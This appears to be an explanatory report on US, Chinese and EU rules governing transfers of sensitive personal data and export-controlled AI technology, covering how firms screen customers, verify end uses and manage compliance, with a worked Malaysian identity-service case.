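Congress passed its own restriction before the Justice Department finished the rule. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act took effect on June 24, 2024, according to Privacy World's *Transferring U.S. Data Overseas* (2025). The act, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces, bars data brokers from giving Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control.

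The law is narrower than the Justice Department's rule because it applies only to brokers, meaning companies that sell data they did not collect directly from the people concerned. But it is stricter in that it has no volume threshold and can cover a foreign company with 20 percent ownership from one of the four countries, whereas the rule requires 50 percent.

The broker law prohibits a broker from selling 500 face templates to a company in Shanghai. The Justice Department's rule doesn't cover a sale that small unless the broker markets the templates as belonging to government staff. A seller that had photographed its own customers would probably not count as a broker, in which case neither law would stop the sale.

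### Chinese and European rules on outbound data

China's March 2024 rules require a company to pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China before it sends abroad the sensitive personal information of at least 10,000 people in a calendar year. Sensitive information includes faces and fingerprints. For ordinary personal information, the threshold is one million people. Smaller transfers of sensitive information generally need a standard contract or a certification, with exceptions for some routine purposes such as managing staff.

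A company needs an assessment before sending any amount of "important data" abroad. The same category appears in China's draft limits on exports of AI models. The requirement is meant to protect both national security and individuals.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) mainly protects individuals. Its transfer rules apply even to one person's data and to any destination outside the European Economic Area. A company can transfer the data if the European Commission has found that the destination protects privacy adequately. Otherwise, the company usually needs safeguards such as standard contractual clauses, and must check that local surveillance laws don't undermine them. Unlike the US rule, the GDPR doesn't cover anonymized data, meaning data that nobody could reasonably trace to a person.

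| Rule | Restricted destinations | Smallest amount of face data covered | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department rule | Six countries and covered persons elsewhere | More than 1,000 people | No sales; security measures for other deals |
| US data broker law | Four countries and companies they control | One person | No transfers by brokers |
| Chinese rules | All foreign countries | One person, with exceptions | Government assessment from 10,000 people |
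| GDPR | All countries outside the European Economic Area | One person | Adequate protection or safeguards |

Because the GDPR is meant to protect privacy, it has caused problems for allies as well as rivals. The EU's highest court struck down data-transfer agreements with the United States in 2015 and 2020, largely over American surveillance. A third agreement has been in place since 2023, but a US Supreme Court decision has raised questions about its future, according to Law360's *Top Privacy And AI Developments Of 2026* (2026).

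The GDPR can still limit Chinese access. In May 2025, Ireland's privacy regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could remotely access European users' data and the company had not shown that the data would be as well protected there. The GDPR required TikTok to account for what Chinese law might let the government do with the data, whereas the US rule would treat similar access to bulk American data as a security problem for the company to manage.

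### Compliance costs and research

Companies complain that the US rule adds duties beyond those in the privacy laws they already follow. TechTarget reported that the rule's requirements are not tied to the GDPR or California's privacy law, so companies need a separate compliance program and an inventory of where they keep each type of data. John Carlin, a partner at the law firm Paul Weiss, said some companies wrongly believed that the rule covered only data brokers.

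The Department of Justice estimated that recordkeeping for restricted transactions would cost 1,400 small and medium-sized companies $960 each a year, or $1.3 million in total, and 100 large companies $225,000 each, or $22.5 million in total. These figures exclude audits and security measures. The department expected the whole rule to affect the economy by at least $100 million a year.

Critics got one clear change. CCIA (2024), a technology trade group, warned that the proposed definition could cover all bulk personal data, sensitive or not. In the final rule, the draft's reference to a set of "bulk data" became a reference to a set of "sensitive personal data".

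Whether researchers can share genomic data with a Chinese institution can depend on who funds the work. A hospital with a federal grant for genomic research can give a Chinese laboratory access to Americans' genomes for that project if the grant's terms allow it. A privately funded hospital generally can't hire the laboratory for the same work, and neither can a hospital whose federal grant covers only equipment. An American and a Chinese researcher can exchange the data for a joint paper if no money or other benefit changes hands, but the American can't accept a grant from a Chinese university that requires sharing the data.

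These exceptions protect some scientific cooperation, but they fit poorly with the rule's purpose, because the genomes are just as useful to an intelligence service no matter who paid for the study. Universities also have to sort their projects by funding and recipient. Some have published guidance for their researchers, such as *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* from CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus.

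### Data that reaches China through other countries

A Chinese buyer can still try to get American data from a company in a third country. When the German company in the example buys the 50,000 templates, it must promise not to resell them to covered persons. The American seller has 14 days to report a suspected violation after learning of it. The Department of Justice expected 300 to 450 such reports a year.

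The promise also appears to bind only the first buyer. The rule doesn't expressly require the German company to put the same clause in its own contracts, so it could sell to a company in Dubai that then sells to one in Shanghai. Some companies go further. Adagio's *US DPA Attachment 2*, for example, also forbids the recipient to let others resell the data to countries of concern.

The rule leaves a larger gap for vendors. An American DNA testing company can store its customers' genomes with a foreign cloud company that is not a covered person, even if the cloud company's staff in China manage the database. The rule would prohibit the American company from hiring those staff directly, but it allows this arrangement unless someone set it up to evade the rule.

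The Justice Department can act against deliberate evasion, for example if a company knows that its vendor is a front for a Chinese one, and it can designate the vendor as a covered person. Closing the gap completely would require American companies to check the hiring of every foreign supplier that handles their data, which would add to the costs they already complain about. But under the present rule, a company that wants cheap technical support has a reason not to ask where its vendor's staff live.

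## How do firms manage the risk of transferring controlled technology?

Most firms manage this risk by following the same steps in the same order. They classify the product, screen the customer and its owners, and find out what the buyer will do with it. Then they apply for a license or record why they don't need one, limit access to the technology, check on it after delivery and report violations. The EAR don't generally require a compliance program, but BIS can reduce the penalty for a violation if the company had a good one.

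### Classifying the product

A chip designer can classify a product from its own specifications. Distributors and data center operators usually rely on the designer's classification code, so they should get it in writing. Security companies have to check whether a tool hides from monitoring software and whether it encrypts data, and makers of identity systems have to distinguish between functions such as fingerprint search and login.

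Developers of AI models learn little from this step, because the control list no longer has an entry for model weights. They depend more on checking who will use the model and for what. A company that holds personal data counts how many Americans are in each dataset and records what kinds of data it has on them, instead of looking up a code.

Companies also need to repeat the assessment when a product changes, because a software update can add encryption or a new kind of search without the sales staff noticing.

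### Screening customers and their owners

The simplest check is to search for the customer's name on the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the US government's main lists of restricted parties. This search misses unlisted subsidiaries. Under the standard in force in December 2026, Entity List restrictions cover a listed company and its branches in the same country, but not a "legally distinct" company that it owns. A listed company can set up a new subsidiary and buy through it until BIS lists the subsidiary too.

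In September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions on listed parties to any foreign company in which they together own 50 percent or more. According to the Federal Register text, the rule creates "an affirmative duty" to determine who owns the other parties to a sale. Liability is strict, so an exporter can break the rule without knowing about the listed owner.

BIS designed the rule to match how the Treasury has long counted ownership in its sanctions. Suppose a listed company owns half of company A, which owns half of company B. The Treasury's method treats A as if it were listed too, so it also covers B, even though the listed company's economic share of B is only a quarter. If several listed companies own a customer, the strictest of their license requirements applies.

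BIS also treats significant minority ownership by a listed entity and overlapping boards of directors as red flags that call for further checks (*Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities*, 2025). DLA Piper (2025) notes that the rule also added Red Flag 29, which requires exporters to resolve any uncertainty about ownership before they go ahead. An exporter that can't must apply for a license or find an exception that applies to the listed owner.

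The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. The United States suspended it on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earths. The suspension was due to end a year later, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued it through January 10, 2027. BIS has not yet considered the public comments on the rule, so companies don't know whether it will return, or in what form. A company with deliveries scheduled for January 2027 has good reason to check now who owns its customers.

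Finding a 50 percent owner would not settle every question anyway, because the rules use different tests of ownership.

| Rule or policy | Owners that matter | Size of stake |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List during the suspension | None, if the customer is a legally distinct company | Not applicable |
| Affiliates Rule | Parties on the Entity List and certain other lists | 50 percent or more in total |
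| Controls on advanced chips and data centers | An ultimate parent based in Macau or Country Group D:5 | No set percentage |
| Justice Department data rule | Countries of concern and covered persons | 50 percent or more in total |
| Anthropic's terms since September 2025 | Companies based in places it doesn't serve, such as China | More than 50 percent |

Data center operators have to search the most widely, because most Chinese companies are not on any list and the Bureau of Industry and Security also expects operators to trace indirect owners. A company register may show who owns shares in a Singaporean customer, but not a private agreement that lets someone in Beijing choose the customer's directors.

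### Establishing the end use

The most detailed official advice for chip sellers is BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It lists 11 warning signs, including customers that have little or no online presence, share an address with a listed party, use a virtual office, or won't reveal where their parent company is based.

One warning sign is that the customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began. This is weak evidence by itself because it is true of nearly every AI company founded since then. The evidence is stronger if the customer also has no staff or website but has ordered thousands of chips.

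Sellers can compare an order with the data center's power supply, which is harder to fake than paperwork. BIS recommends asking both the buyer and the data center for a written statement that the data center has enough power, cooling and space for the servers and that the end user may operate there. For example, 1,000 standard servers, each with eight H100s, need about 10 megawatts in total. If the building has a 2-megawatt connection, most of the servers are probably going somewhere else. Because a dishonest buyer could forge these statements, the guidance also recommends confirming them through visits or independent audits.

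The guidance calls for extra scrutiny of data centers that can power at least 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. That cutoff is now too high. Ten megawatts would run about 7,800 H100s, which have roughly ten times the computing power that a data center can supply to Chinese companies without a license under the November rule. A supplier that scrutinized only sites above the cutoff would miss many smaller ones that could exceed the new limit.

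BIS also suggests that customers sign a certification that names the end user, gives the installation address, and lists the items and their ECCNs. Cloud providers would state that they are not training models for companies based in China or other D:5 countries. Customers would also promise to pass the EAR's requirements on to their own buyers. Smugglers will lie on the certification, but a false statement gives the seller evidence that the buyer deceived it, and a refusal to sign is a reason for suspicion.

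Surveillance vendors have to consider how a buyer might use the product as well as who the buyer is. A national police force is easy to identify, but it may be the party most likely to misuse the product. In September 2020, the State Department published voluntary guidance for companies that sell surveillance products to foreign governments. It advises them to review the buyer's human rights record and laws, consider how someone could misuse the product, and put protections in the contract.

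Such a review can lead a company to refuse a legal sale. In 2019, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had declined to install facial recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that the research group Freedom House rated "not free". Microsoft did not name the country, so outsiders can't tell whether a competitor took the contract.

Developers of models with hacking abilities often can't inspect a customer's project, so they verify users and release the models in stages. In February 2026, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a program in which users confirm their identity to get fewer restrictions on defensive security work. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos 5 is similar. These checks are company policies, and US law has not required them for ordinary use of a hosted model since Commerce withdrew its June 2026 letter.

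### Licenses, exceptions and records

A company that finds a warning sign has to resolve it, apply for a license or drop the sale. It should also write down what it found, because the reasons for its decision will be hard to reconstruct if an investigator asks about them four years later. The EAR require companies to keep export records for five years.

To get a license to sell H200s to China, an exporter must give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the chip's specifications, including its peak power consumption, and explain any changes since the model first went on sale. Before the chips leave the United States, the exporter must also send BIS a certificate from an independent laboratory, which can confirm that they are H200s. A careful exporter would also match the serial numbers of the chips it ships with those that arrive, because only delivery records can show that the chips reached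 the approved building.

Firms also need to keep records when they use a license exception. A company that sells penetration-testing software under License Exception ACE doesn't apply to BIS for a license, so its own file may be the only evidence that the sale qualified. The file should show who the buyer is and that the owner of the target network agreed to the test.

### Controlling what staff can see

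An employee can cause an illegal export by opening a file. Companies therefore keep controlled technology in separate repositories, limit who has a password and log each use. They need different access limits for technology and personal data, because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) restrict access mainly by nationality and location, while the Justice Department's data rule restricts it mainly by residence and employer.

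The table compares five hypothetical employees of an American company with no Chinese owner. Each asks for access to face templates of 50,000 Americans and to chip technology that requires a license for export to China.

| Employee | Chip technology | Face templates |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen in Ohio on a temporary visa | Deemed export to China | No restriction |
| Chinese citizen in Ohio with US permanent residency | No license needed | No restriction |
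| American living in Shenzhen | Export to China | No restriction |
| Chinese citizen living in Shenzhen | Export to China | Security requirements apply |
| Chinese citizen living in Singapore | Export to Singapore, and possibly a deemed reexport to China | No restriction, unless the Justice Department has designated the person |

An employer can't avoid these questions by hiring only US citizens. The Immigration and Nationality Act generally bans discrimination by citizenship status against citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents. The EAR don't treat people in any of these groups as foreign persons, so they can see controlled technology in the United States without a license. A job advertisement that asks for "US citizens only" because of the EAR is therefore likely to break the law without reducing the company's risk of an export violation.

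General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle Justice Department allegations over how it screened workers. The department found that the company had combined its export checks with its checks on the right to work, and had required permanent residents to show a foreign passport. It is safer for firms to keep the two checks separate and ask everyone in a role with access to controlled technology the same questions about their status.

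A data center operator that wants to rent computing power to Chinese companies without a license can restrict them to a separate pool of, for example, 700 H100s, which is just under the limit in the November rule. The software that assigns work to machines has to enforce this limit, because cloud systems automatically move jobs to free chips and could otherwise take a customer over the threshold at busy times.

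Outsiders can also steal controlled technology. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) describes US data centers as attractive targets because they hold controlled chips and large amounts of sensitive data, and depend on control systems that intruders can manipulate. The law firm recommends security measures at every stage of a data center's life. These measures can also protect model weights from theft.

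### Checking after delivery and reporting violations

A sale that is legal at delivery can lead to a violation later. Chip sellers can check serial numbers during repairs, visit the site or ask the customer to run software that reports where the chips are. Data center operators need to rescreen existing customers because a tenant may change owners. If a Chinese company buys a Malaysian tenant that uses 1,000 H100s, the operator may need a license to keep serving it, even if the chips and programs stay the same.

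Software companies have more control over their products after a sale than hardware companies do. A vendor can design a security testing tool to stop working unless the vendor renews the customer's license each month, and an AI developer can close a customer's account immediately. A surveillance vendor can withhold updates from a police force that misuses its product, but a system running on the force's own servers may keep working without the updates.

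A company that discovers an illegal export must stop dealing with the item or risk committing a further violation. The EAR generally forbid anyone to sell, service, move or finance an item they know was exported illegally. An engineer who learns that a server was smuggled should therefore not repair it until the company has spoken to its lawyers or BIS.

A company that finds a violation can voluntarily disclose it to BIS. For a serious violation, it generally sends a short notice first and a full account within 180 days. Disclosure usually reduces the penalty, which can otherwise reach twice the value of the transaction. Since 2023, BIS has treated deliberately hiding a significant violation as a reason to increase the penalty. Companies still have a difficult choice, because disclosure can start an investigation that might otherwise never have happened.

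### Nvidia's board committee

These steps work only if someone can stop a profitable sale. On November 17, 2026, Nvidia announced a permanent board committee to oversee national security policy, export compliance and trade risk. CBS News' *Nvidia's board forms export oversight panel after scrutiny over China chip sales* linked the committee to growing concern that the company had let restricted products reach China.

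Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs the National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. The other members are Stephen C. Neal and John O. Dabiri. The committee will meet at least once a quarter, both with management and on its own, and will hire outside experts in law, national security and trade compliance.

The most important change may be who Nvidia's compliance staff report to. The company's existing national security and trade compliance teams now report directly to the committee. They also report to the chief executive on daily operations. Colette Kress was interim chief executive when *Nvidia's interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance* (Estrada, 2026) described the arrangement. A chief executive has to meet sales targets, so a compliance officer who wants to refuse a large order needs another way to reach the board.

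It is unclear from the announcement whether the committee can block a sale or will publish its findings. Directors who meet four times a year can't examine individual orders, but they could ask how many orders the teams refused, how many customer sites they visited and how many chips they couldn't locate. Outsiders will struggle to judge the committee unless Nvidia publishes some of those figures.

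### A worked case: an identity service in Malaysia

Suppose a company based in Kuala Lumpur runs an identity service for a Malaysian ministry. An American company owns 60 percent of the Kuala Lumpur company, and a technology company based in Shenzhen owns 40 percent. The service can search for an unknown person's face among millions of records. It runs on 1,000 H100s rented from a Malaysian data center operator that imported them legally in 2025.

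A Singaporean security contractor tests the service by attacking it with an American program that evades antivirus software and has no encryption. One of the contractor's engineers works in Shanghai. The table gives an order for resolving the questions, starting with those that could stop the whole project.

| Order | Question | Answer on these facts | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who controls the identity company? | The American owner, so the operator doesn't need a data center license for this customer | The Shenzhen company gains control or uses the chips for its own work |
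| 2 | Is a listed party involved? | Not if the Shenzhen company is unlisted | BIS lists it, and it takes part in a purchase or its stake reaches 50 percent after the Affiliates Rule returns |
| 3 | Does the operator need more chips? | No | It orders more, which requires a license |
| 4 | What does the system search? | Faces, which are not on the US control list | The company adds a fingerprint search |
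| 5 | Who receives the testing program? | Staff in Singapore, under License Exception ACE | The engineer in Shanghai gets a copy |
| 6 | Whose records are in the system? | Malaysians', which the US data rule doesn't cover | It also holds the faces of more than 1,000 Americans |
| 7 | Who supplied the AI model? | The American owner | The Shenzhen company supplies a model that China restricts |

The lawyers should first establish whether the Shenzhen company controls the customer, because 1,000 H100s are well above the limit in the November rule. Its 40 percent stake doesn't make it the parent, but a shareholder agreement might, so they should check in that agreement who appoints the directors and who can dismiss the chief executive. If the Shenzhen company is in control, the operator needs a license or has to reduce the rental to 758 chips.

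The Shenzhen shareholder could also cause a problem without controlling anything if it trained its own models on the cluster, because the operator would then be supplying computing power to a Chinese company. Only the chips used for that work should count toward the limit, so the identity company could keep the shareholder out of the system or record how much computing power it uses.

Even if the Shenzhen company is on the Entity List, its 40 percent stake in the identity company is below the Affiliates Rule's threshold. But suppliers would have to ask about the other shareholders. If the American owner sold a 10 percent stake to a second listed company, the two listed owners would together hold half, which meets the threshold. Once the rule returned, suppliers would need a license to send the identity company any item subject to the EAR that those owners' listings cover, possibly even an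 ordinary laptop.

The chips already in Malaysia don't need a new export license. An order for 500 more would need one, because the data center operator is Malaysian. According to Morrison Foerster, the exemption for American-headquartered companies covers end users as well as the companies that receive the chips. The identity company has an American parent, but it isn't clear whether a company that only rents chips counts as an end user. The operator should ask BIS before relying on the exemption. It should also ask whether giving existing chips to a new customer counts as a transfer within Malaysia.

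An application for those 500 chips would also let BIS review the identity service on human rights grounds, although the face search itself needs no license. Officials could ask whether the ministry lets the police search the records. The company should settle this before the operator applies, for example by requiring a court order for police searches.

The contractor's problem is easier to fix, because it could give the work to someone in Singapore. Sending the program to Shanghai would need a license, since ACE generally doesn't cover a private company's routine testing from China. Under BIS's older position on hosted software, the engineer there might be able to operate a copy hosted in Singapore without a license, as long as they couldn't download it. The contractor should also get the ministry's written permission for each test, because ACE doesn't cover unauthorized attacks on systems.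 If the contractor also uses an AI model for testing, the model's developer may refuse to serve the Shanghai engineer under its own policies.

The data rule matters only if the service has registered more than 1,000 Americans, for example as foreign residents. It would then apply mainly to the American owner. That owner could not sell copies of those Americans' records to the Shenzhen company, and could let the company maintain the database only under the required security measures. Malaysian law would still govern everyone else's records.

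The Shenzhen company may need permission from its own government if it supplies the technology. Installing a private copy of a restricted large model in Malaysia would require a Chinese license once the draft catalogue takes effect. Until then, it would probably require registration.

### What careful checks can't solve

A company can check a customer's ownership and still miss a hidden owner. People can hold shares for someone else under a private contract, and some countries don't publish shareholders' names. Federal Register materials for the Affiliates Rule acknowledge "opaque ownership structures" and limited access to accurate data. Asking for more documents catches careless evasion, but a well-funded front company can still pass because it can have a real office, a registered director and a plausible business plan.

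The law deals with this uncertainty inconsistently. Under the Affiliates Rule, a company can be liable even if a customer deceived it. The November rule on data centers applies only if the supplier has "knowledge", so a supplier that asks careful questions can take on a duty that a less curious one might hope to avoid. BIS warns companies not to "self-blind", but careless companies still have an advantage, because investigators have to show what a company understood at the time, which is easier if it kept thorough records.

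In May 2025, BIS warned the whole industry that certain Chinese AI chips, such as some of Huawei's Ascend processors, had probably been made in violation of US rules. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that the guidance in effect treats companies as knowing what BIS knows. After such a warning, a data center operator can't easily claim that it had no reason to suspect the chips.

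The law firm Hughes Hubbard points out that BIS may put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support weapons programs or military intelligence in embargoed countries, even if nobody violated the EAR. A foreign cloud provider therefore has to consider how officials will see a customer, as well as whether the law allows the contract.

#### Conflicting laws

Chinese law can punish a company for following American rules. Under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, Chinese companies can sue other companies that help carry out foreign measures Beijing considers discriminatory. China's Data Security Law also forbids giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without approval. If BIS asks an American company how its Shanghai subsidiary screened a customer, the subsidiary may need the Chinese government's permission to send its records.

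Research that helps companies comply with export controls can also lead to retaliation. In October 2025, China put TechInsights, the firm that found a TSMC-made die in a Huawei processor, on its "unreliable entity list" and restricted Chinese organizations from working with it. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping records in the country where they will need them and giving commercial reasons for refusing a sale when those reasons are true. But no internal procedure can satisfy both laws when one country requires a refusal and another penalizes it.

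#### Small companies

Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and ownership databases over many sales. BIS expected the Affiliates Rule to be manageable because companies should already be checking ownership for Treasury sanctions. That expectation is reasonable for a bank or a large chip distributor, but less so for a ten-person security company that has never checked more than a customer's name.

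Official time estimates don't show how much work compliance takes. BIS estimates half an hour for a license application and 15 hours for a request to change or remove a listing, but neither figure includes work such as tracing a customer's shareholders through three countries.

A small company may decide it is cheaper to refuse every customer with a Chinese connection. This policy prevents many violations but also excludes legal customers, such as a Singaporean start-up with one minority investor in Shanghai. BIS could reduce such refusals by publishing the names of subsidiaries it already knows are majority-owned by listed companies. It said in 2025 that it might provide guidance on such subsidiaries, as the Treasury does. A list would help small exporters most, though they would still have to check companies that weren't on it.
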